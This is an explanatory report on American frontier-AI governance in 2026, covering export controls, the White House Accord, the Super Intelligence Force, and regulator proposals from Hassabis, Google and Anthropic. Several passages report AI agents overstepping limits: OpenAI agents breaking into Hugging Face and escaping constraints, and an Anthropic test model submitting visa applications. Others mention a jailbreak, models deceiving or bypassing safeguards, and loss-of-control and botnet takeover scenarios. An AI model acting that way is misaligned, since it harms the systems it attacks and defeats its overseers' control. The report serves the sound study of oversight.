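On 12 June the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had taken security concerns about them to Bessent, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* explained that Amazon had flagged a jailbreak, a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

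The controls barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both models, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Presumably Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. On 26 June the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked, without explaining why.

No one had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be for the government to step in. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared scale of severity might have made the export controls unnecessary. Biden's order had required companies to tell the government whether their models could be jailbroken, and Trump had scrapped that requirement.

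In the last week of June, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI also made significant changes at the government's request before releasing Sol.

Both companies were able to release their models widely in July, after negotiations with several agencies. The White House then said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. That statement fits the wording of the June order but is hard to reconcile with a launch list the government had approved.

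The government had already treated the two companies differently in the spring. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House cited national security grounds when it stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. It looked less closely at OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had both tested that model and found it almost as capable as Mythos.

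### Why the companies asked for formal rules

Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this case-by-case approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. One of them called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said companies needed a formal process and wanted Washington to put one into an executive order or a law.

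The executives were right in their narrow comparison with Biden. His administration never tried to block a model's release inside the United States, although its last rule would have controlled exports of chips and model parameters to some countries. Republicans and the industry still called his mandatory reporting an overreach at the time.

Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in Biden's Commerce Department, told Politico that the new approach was "opaque, almost vibes-based" and amounted to an almost complete moratorium on releases. The moratorium claim proved too strong, since GPT-5.6 Sol was widely available within weeks. More convincingly, he said the confusion arose because the administration had dismissed the risks, so it had done no preparatory work and hired no experts. Figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, support this explanation. It estimates that CAISI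 would need $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's own AI Action Plan, more than five times its budget.

Dean Ball, who wrote the Action Plan, called the administration's security concerns entirely legitimate but thought it was probably overreacting to them. He was about to take a senior job at OpenAI, so he had an interest in the outcome, although he said he was glad the White House had started to take AI safety seriously.

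In reply, the White House spokesperson Liz Huston pointed to faster permits for AI infrastructure and to Trump's order against state regulation. She said his goal was continued American dominance in AI. None of this addressed the complaint that companies could not predict what the government would ask for.

The companies' public statements are a poor guide to what they thought, because they need official goodwill for their next releases. Altman said on CNBC that the talks over GPT-5.6 had been "a very productive process", but Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the government's demands as excessive. An adviser to several laboratories told Politico that companies were afraid to push for clarity because the government might retaliate, for instance with export controls.

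### Bessent's plan for a body like FINRA

In July, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would vet the safety of models and report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. Technology companies and Wall Street firms would set the safety standards together. The technology companies would get more predictable treatment, and the financial firms would get some protection against models that could break into their systems. Demis Hassabis published a similar proposal the same week.

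Much was still undecided, including which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do. The SEC's role would have been difficult to settle. The law requires brokers to belong to FINRA, but no such law covers AI developers, so the administration would have needed Congress to pass one or companies to join voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic were also privately held, so the SEC oversaw them much less than it oversaw listed companies, though both were considering selling shares to the public.

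When Bloomberg reported on the plan, Wiles was reviewing it and Trump had not yet seen it. A White House official said only that the administration was considering multiple proposals. The plan did not become policy. In September Trump instead backed an arrangement in which each company monitors itself and hires its own auditor.

The timing probably hurt the case for a regulator. On the Friday of that week, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and shares in AI companies fell. Sacks called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models.

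### Who was on which side

Bessent was the senior official most closely associated with formal oversight. Sacks opposed it most persistently and continued to advise Trump without a formal post.

Wiles's position is less clear. In May she publicly rejected Hassett's comparison with the FDA, but two months later she was reviewing a plan for a regulator. Bloomberg noted that she usually joins a policy debate only when the issue could hurt the president politically and requires many agencies to coordinate. Her review therefore shows that the White House took the issue seriously, but not that she supported the plan.

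Vance's speech in Paris put him among the sceptics, but most of the evidence from 2026 is about his staff. According to Semafor, Musk and the other callers in May found allies in Vance's office and at the National Economic Council, even though Hassett, who runs the council, had suggested licensing only a week earlier. Officials therefore disagreed within individual offices as well as between them.

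CAISI might have been the natural place for a regulator, but it was in a weak position to argue for the role. Its director, Chris Fall, was newly appointed when it announced the May agreements, and by November the office had no permanent head. The June order gave the lead on testing to agencies with far more money and influence.

### The September Accord

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and more incidents followed. Researchers' warnings intensified, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Trump rejected new guardrails. He argued that a slowdown could help Chinese companies and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP story.

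On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which both build models and run many of the data centres that others rely on, did not sign. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, each signatory promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do, a team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee to oversee the team.

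These promises closely resemble the accounting rules for American listed companies, which must also maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the audit. But the Accord lacks three features of the accounting system: compulsory rules, a public body that inspects the auditors, and possible prison terms for executives who certify false accounts.

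Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. No agency has to approve the auditor or read the auditor's report, and a company that abandons the Accord breaks no law by doing so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might still try to treat a broken public promise as deception, but an accord about internal controls would be an awkward basis for such a case.

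### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

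Clayton has no background in technology, but he knows financial regulation well. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* noted that he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The SEC supervises FINRA, so if the administration ever returned to Bessent's plan, the head of its task force would already understand how that kind of body works.

The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing it. It will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and how they could respond better, including with their existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The task force could therefore still recommend a regulator, though its members have given no sign that they will.

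At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted its charter and began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it also asked the president's science advisers for a study of risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

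But they warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about such incidents. The task force only coordinates policy and cannot fine a company for reporting late, but Ferguson and other members run agencies that could cause problems for such a company.

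The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It is the department's main contact with Clayton's group and focuses on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, also calls for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

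Clayton's group met the Accord's six signatories on 3 December, and the White House then published the first deadlines, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways |
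| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee that reviews compliance |

The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards for the auditors to check. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different version. Still, the deadlines are specific enough for outsiders to see whether the companies have hired auditors.

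### Do the stated reasons hold up?

Trump's main reason was competition with China, and it has some force. Semafor described the American lead as tenuous. If the lead is only a few months, a 90-day review could use up much of it. The argument is weaker against the 30 days in the June order, especially if government testers can work while the company is still running its own tests. It hardly applies to the option some officials favoured in May, which would let the government see a model first but not hold it back.

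Kimi K3 does not support Sacks's version of the argument either. Moonshot unveiled it about five weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, and a company needs longer than that to develop a frontier model. American companies may have lost some customers because of the June restrictions, but the restrictions can't be the reason a Chinese company had built a strong competitor.

Clayton made a more careful case, telling the Wall Street Journal that not being first increases the risks from America's adversaries, and that being first makes it easier to deal with them. This is reasonable for dangers from other countries, but being first does not help with a model that escapes its developer's control, because the leading country is likely to face that problem first.

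The growth argument against a regulator is less developed. In November Trump wrote that states could become rich from AI and that only "foolish leadership" would refuse, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). He was apparently talking about data centres, which many communities oppose because of the electricity and water they use. A regulator that tested a few models a year would not stop anyone from building a data centre. Delayed releases do cost AI companies revenue, but in June the companies complained that delays were unpredictable and asked for formal rules to prevent this. The economy also includes the banks that wanted protection from hacking.

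Sacks's fear that a voluntary order would lead to licensing in practice was better founded, because something like it happened within weeks. But officials imposed it through export controls, which they could have used whether or not Trump had signed the order. Blocking the May draft did nothing to prevent that, and a formal process with published criteria and a deadline might have limited it.

Distrust of the warnings also mattered. One of Axios' sources dismissed the May order as "just something doomers wanted", and Townhall, a conservative outlet, attributed much of the talk of rogue AI to science fiction. Predictions that AI will wipe out humanity are speculative, and even Anthropic and OpenAI thought the government had overreacted in June, but the break-in at Hugging Face really happened. Trump's claim that law enforcement is enough fits that case poorly, because prosecutors look for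 a person who meant to commit a crime, and here OpenAI's own agents had slipped out of their constraints. The administration seems to accept at least this part of the warnings, since the controls it agreed with the six companies in December are meant to stop models from doing this again.

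## What did Google DeepMind propose, and why did rivals welcome it?

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a body very similar to the one in Bessent's plan, which Bloomberg reported on three days later. He had spent months describing the idea to the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials, and he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that he stopped running Google's AI work in August, now chairs the laboratory and plans to spend more time on policy.

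Hassabis argued that companies and countries were racing so hard that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He told Axios that the AI-driven cyber risks of 2026 were "warning shots". He thought that within 18 months the same hacking abilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could exist in open-weight models that no government could control.

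### How the Standards Body would work

Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a Standards Body, which could be a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, much like FINRA. It would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. Any model that reached the threshold would count as frontier-class, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below the threshold, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

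The body would keep updating the threshold as AI improved. Hassabis did not say whether the threshold should follow the best models or stay at the level where the danger begins. If it follows the best models, a model that was dangerous enough to test in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, even though it would be just as useful to a hacker. If it stays fixed, more companies will cross it every year and the exemption for start-ups will gradually disappear. Hassabis's warning about open-weight models is a reason to prefer the fixed level.

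A Frontier Lab would share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would test whether the model could contribute to cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. They would also look for signs that it deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards when it works as an agent. Some checks would cover the developer's practices, such as whether AI-generated images carry a digital watermark and whether the model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories in areas related to national security.

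At first the body would consult the companies when developing its tests. But a company can train a model to do well on questions it has already seen, so Hassabis wanted the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies. It would also replace tests that had become too easy, perhaps every three months to begin with.

All of this would be voluntary at first. Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", formal rules could quickly follow, and a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the American market. That would be a form of licensing, even if a private body gave the permission. He did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. Making the tests mandatory would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

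The rules could cover frontier-class models from any country, whether open or closed. They should work for a foreign company with American customers, which would lose those customers if its model failed. They would work much less well for a foreign open-weight model, since the developer may earn nothing in the United States and Americans could download the parameters from a server abroad. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, added that a government could build a powerful model for its own military and would have no reason to submit it.

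Most of the money would come from the industry, because the body would have to pay for leading researchers and enough computing power to test large models. In the essay, Hassabis promised a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members would hold a majority. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, sitting beside people from industry and government.

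### The provision for a slowdown

Hassabis's most drastic idea, which he covered in only part of a sentence, was that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. This is the main part of his plan that would affect models before they are nearly ready for release, so it matters for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. But he did not explain what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last, or whether a company could refuse to take part.

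A slowdown could also conflict with competition law, which generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that this could harm paying subscribers.

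Competition officials have been sceptical of giving the companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* pointed out that the government's 2014 guidance concerns sharing technical information about cyber threats. It does not necessarily protect agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A slowdown under a federal law would therefore carry much less legal risk for the companies than one they arranged among themselves.

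### Google's earlier paper asked for less

Google had published its own plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), on 25 June, less than three weeks before the essay. The plan proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise, possibly the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. The two plans look similar, but FARO would begin by checking companies' procedures and would not test the models itself.

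Each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out levels of risk, the precautions for each level, and a plan for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed this framework and applied appropriate testing standards. An outside auditor hired by the developer would check each year whether it had followed the framework. Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as self-certification and contrast it with a government power to block releases. Google wants every framework to cover the same subjects, but until FARO adopted common standards, a company could write a weak framework and pass its audits by following it.

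Google would also limit the auditors to a predefined set of documents, such as the technical summaries that companies publish with their models. A company could respond to the findings and offer a plan to address them before the auditor finished the report. The report would then go to FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

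Some of this caution is reasonable. A public report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and auditors do not yet have agreed technical standards to apply. Google expects FARO to adopt such standards over time, and companies could then have to submit the models themselves to independent auditors. Google gave no date for that step.

Google's plan is clearer than Hassabis's about which models to cover. FARO could start with the threshold of 10^26 operations and soon replace it with a measure of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That ties the rule to specific dangers, so a model would not become exempt merely because newer ones were more capable.

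| | Google's paper, June 2026 | Hassabis's essay and interview, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Computing power at first, then dangerous abilities | Models above a threshold on regularly updated benchmarks |
| Check before release | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | The body tests the model for up to 30 days |
| Role of outside auditors | Check procedures every year; later, perhaps the models | Help with the tests and develop new ones |
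| Compulsory stage | Audits of the models could become compulsory | Models would have to pass before US deployment |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no stated proportion | Independent majority |
| Slowdown | No provision | The body could coordinate one |

Hassabis published his essay as a personal manifesto, so his support for compulsory testing did not necessarily commit Google. In November, Pielemeier and colleagues still relied on the June paper for the company's position.

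### What the rivals said and what they promised

Other technology leaders were unusually friendly to the proposal. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", and Musk said it was a good starting point for discussions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the idea "important", according to The Information, a technology news site. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division, endorsed it. Even David Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier models, Kahn reported.

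None of these remarks committed a company to anything, whether submitting models, helping pay for the tests, or holding back a model that failed. Musk's "starting point" leaves him room to reject almost any particular rule. Martin Peers of The Information wrote that such accolades "won't get us far".

The leaders of the other two main laboratories had their own plans. Altman was promoting the US-led international forum in the Financial Times, while Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it opened, Axios explained. Hassabis told Axios that the other leaders agreed with him at a high level. He was probably right, but their agreement was roughly limited to the view that someone should test frontier models.

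Microsoft's position in 2026 is less clear. Its 2023 blueprint asked for a licence before deployment, which is much stricter than the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan and fairly close to the compulsory stage. Pielemeier and colleagues noted that its president, Brad Smith, has more recently criticised the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Suleyman said around the start of December that there was "no path forward without regulation", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Microsoft evidently wants rules, but these statements do not show whether it would still accept a licence requirement for its own models.

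The timing helps explain why rivals welcomed the plan so warmly. Hassabis told Axios that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models had been "a bit of a wake-up call". A month of testing by specialists under published rules was more attractive than improvised government orders. The plan also suited the political climate, in Kahn's view, because the Trump administration had rejected licensing and was likely to prefer a body that cost taxpayers nothing.

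Supporting the plan also committed the companies to little. The main laboratories already gave models to CAISI before release, so a second voluntary review would have changed little for them, and they could have left if it went badly. The harder duties would come later, and the companies would have plenty of time to influence them. Their praise may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of what they would accept once a test could block a release.

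Sacks's approval also had limits. At the end of November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. Sacks called this "regulatory capture" and argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs but companies with many small custom models could not, Ya Libnan reported.

### Would a body funded by AI companies be too lenient?

A regulator that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason not to upset them, and critics of the proposal could point to the complaints Kahn collected about FINRA itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Whistleblowers have said that it did little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were so low that some larger firms find it cheaper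 to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

SLCG Economic Consulting offered more specific evidence from FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to none that year. SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, based on public information about customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to firms that FINRA had expelled. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it is not a neutral observer, and one year is a short time to judge a new rule. Even so, caution alone does not easily explain why FINRA restricted none of these firms.

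These complaints do not prove that industry money made FINRA lenient. Taxpayer-funded agencies can be lenient too, as the FAA was with the Boeing 737 MAX. Bennett's point about fines would also matter less for an AI regulator that could keep a model off the market, because a delay would cost a large laboratory far more than a few million dollars. But the body Hassabis proposed would not have that power in its voluntary stage, when it would most need the companies' goodwill.

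The comparison with credit-rating agencies, which Nguyen and colleagues consider the closest parallel, only partly fits Hassabis's plan. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could take its mortgage securities to another. AI developers couldn't do the same under Hassabis's plan, because there would be only one Standards Body. The comparison fits Google's plan better because each developer would hire its own auditor.

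Companies can put pressure on their evaluators through model access as well as money. Developers currently decide for each release whether to give outsiders access, under non-disclosure agreements, so an evaluator that reaches harsh conclusions about one model may worry about losing access to the next. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and model access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

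Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, focuses on who writes the standards. It accepts that AI laboratories' expertise should inform the rules but argues that companies that could gain from weak oversight cannot write their own. As evidence, it points to developers that have retreated from their safety commitments over the past year. ARI wants compulsory standards, ultimately set by the government, with penalties that do not depend on political whims.

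Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now leads research at the nonprofit LawZero, worried more about the voluntary start. He told reporters he understood the practical case for it but said there had to be a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards, Kahn reported.

The history of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, one of Google's own examples, supports Bengio. It sets reliability standards for the power grid, which electricity companies followed voluntarily for decades. The standards became compulsory only after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. Congress passed a law in 2005 that allowed for binding standards, and the first ones took effect in 2007.

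### How far the replies meet these objections

Hassabis's main protection against leniency is the board's independent majority, which would stop the laboratories from outvoting everyone else. FINRA's board also has a majority of public members, but the complaints about weak enforcement arose anyway. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which changes in the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities.

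The staff could also have conflicts of interest, because few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for a laboratory or may want to. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask for conflict rules, and for stable careers so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step toward one at a laboratory. These measures would probably do more to limit conflicts of interest than adding another independent board member.

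Funding the standards separately, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, would answer much of ARI's objection. A body could still apply the standards leniently, but the companies would not have paid for writing them. Neither Hassabis nor Google proposed this split, and someone other than the companies would have to provide the money.

Another of Google's examples, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, suggests a way to do that. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron's collapse discredited the accounting profession's self-regulation. The board inspects audit firms but gets most of its income from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't threaten to cut the board's budget. An AI regulator could similarly charge large business users of AI a compulsory fee. Even a compulsory fee on the laboratories would help, since none could stop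 paying after a bad result.

Google argues that frontier AI moves too fast for traditional bureaucracy. A private body could probably replace its tests every few months more easily than a federal agency could rewrite a regulation. This is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of statutes, but it does not answer the complaint about leniency, because a fast regulator can also be lenient. The private body would also lose some of its speed if a federal agency had to approve each rule, as the SEC does for FINRA.

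The government's lack of expertise is a better argument for an outside body. The Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall then held the job for about three months before resigning in July, according to Kahn. A private body could pay market salaries and would be less exposed to such political disputes. Gadinis (2026) likewise preferred independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

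But the need for expertise justifies good salaries and a large budget, which don't require giving the laboratories seats on the board. The FDA collects fees from drug companies without letting them vote on its decisions. These replies also don't resolve Bengio's objection, because a better board or a faster, richer organisation wouldn't make anyone submit a model, and the plan needs a deadline and a law to do that.

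### The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building

On 15 September, with no federal body in sight, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been discussing the idea before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* described the project as the body that Hassabis had proposed.

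Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body that, unlike the one Google DeepMind proposed, would not be overseen by the government, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Stan was relaying a report by The Information, which relied on unnamed sources, and had not verified it independently. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering several well-known people as chief executive. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

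The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Stan found no account of its enforcement powers. The founders modelled it on FINRA, but no law would require laboratories to belong, so a laboratory could leave and keep selling its models. The authority would have to rely on contracts with its members and bad publicity, unless large customers or insurers began to insist on membership.

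Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear as founders in these reports. Microsoft, whose leaders had praised Hassabis's idea in July, is absent, as are Meta and SpaceX. The authority's standards will cover only part of frontier AI development unless the other large developers join, but smaller companies may then worry more about its power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

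By early December the founders had apparently not announced a launch, and one of them, Amodei, was asking for a legal mandate, which such a body could not deliver. He wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", Ya Libnan reported. All three have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported, so they will probably choose those auditors before the new authority is ready to certify any.

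## What do Anthropic and OpenAI want a regulator to be able to do?

The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up could not legally stop any of them from releasing a model. Anthropic has said since June 2026 that the government should be able to block a release, but the bill it circulated in Congress that autumn would have allowed this only in very narrow circumstances. OpenAI has asked for compulsory national rules but has been much less specific about what should happen when a model fails a test.

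### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws that required companies to disclose what they were doing, such as California's SB 53. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody had known in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the dangers would appear, so detailed rules could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought the hacking abilities of Mythos had removed that doubt. He now wanted regulation like the FAA's, with mandatory tests and government power to block or reverse a model's release. He wrote that even stricter rules might be necessary if AI later came to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

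The rules proposed in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse.

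A covered company would test its own models, publish a summary of the results, and report on its overall level of risk every six months. It would have to tell a government agency about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. It would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see the uncensored risk report and the company's most capable models and then publish a review. Anthropic worried that companies would look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that a shared industry fund could pay them.

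Anthropic gave legislators several options they could combine to give an agency the power to block models. The agency could act if a company had skipped a required report or evaluation, or if its evaluator was unqualified, not independent enough, or without enough time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the company's safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could have the company restrict a model that people were already using.

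Anthropic also listed ways to prevent abuse of this power. Congress could make the agency sue instead of issuing orders itself. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could get a provisional measure, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, whoever made them.

The June framework would let the agency block a model, but this power is weaker than the FAA's. The FAA must approve an aircraft design in advance, whereas a company under this framework could release a model without approval. The evaluator would review the company's latest six-monthly risk report, which might be older than the model. The finding of catastrophic risk also concerns models "as deployed", so Congress would need clearer wording to let the agency stop a model before its first release.

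Anthropic said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Congress should override only the state rules on the specific subjects the federal law covered. A company that followed the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

### The September essay on pace

By September, Amodei thought testing finished models was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

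Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study, but the models of 2026 were strong enough. He thought an extra year or two before AI became critically capable would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law prevented this. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators.

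An embedded evaluator could see problems during training that a test shortly before release would miss. Amodei's evaluators would check and report but have no veto. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors belong to agencies that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR is a nonprofit, so it would have to persuade the company or alert someone with legal authority.

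### The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, Business Today reported. The thresholds resemble those in California's laws.

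Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the companies and their models. A company could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found that one of the listed risks was imminent would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

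The Commerce Department would then need an order from a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. The draft barred every other federal agency and official from halting a model's development, release or internal use on their own authority.

The draft would have overridden state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, outside audits, and reporting of critical incidents. Disclosure and incident reporting are the core of SB 53. Companies would have had similar federal duties instead, including safety frameworks, a report on each new model, and protection for whistleblowers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, noted that the draft would not have overridden state laws on child safety and civil rights.

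The draft was considerably narrower than the June framework, despite what the spokesperson said. It dropped automated research from the dangers that could justify blocking a model. The risk had to be imminent as well as significant. Commerce also needed a judge's approval to stop a model even briefly, although in June Anthropic had suggested provisional measures for this situation.

### The backlash and Anthropic's defence

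Safety advocates mostly found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it might prevent stronger laws later. According to Stanciuc, Hashim also objected that evaluators could certify themselves, because the draft set no standards or licences for them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

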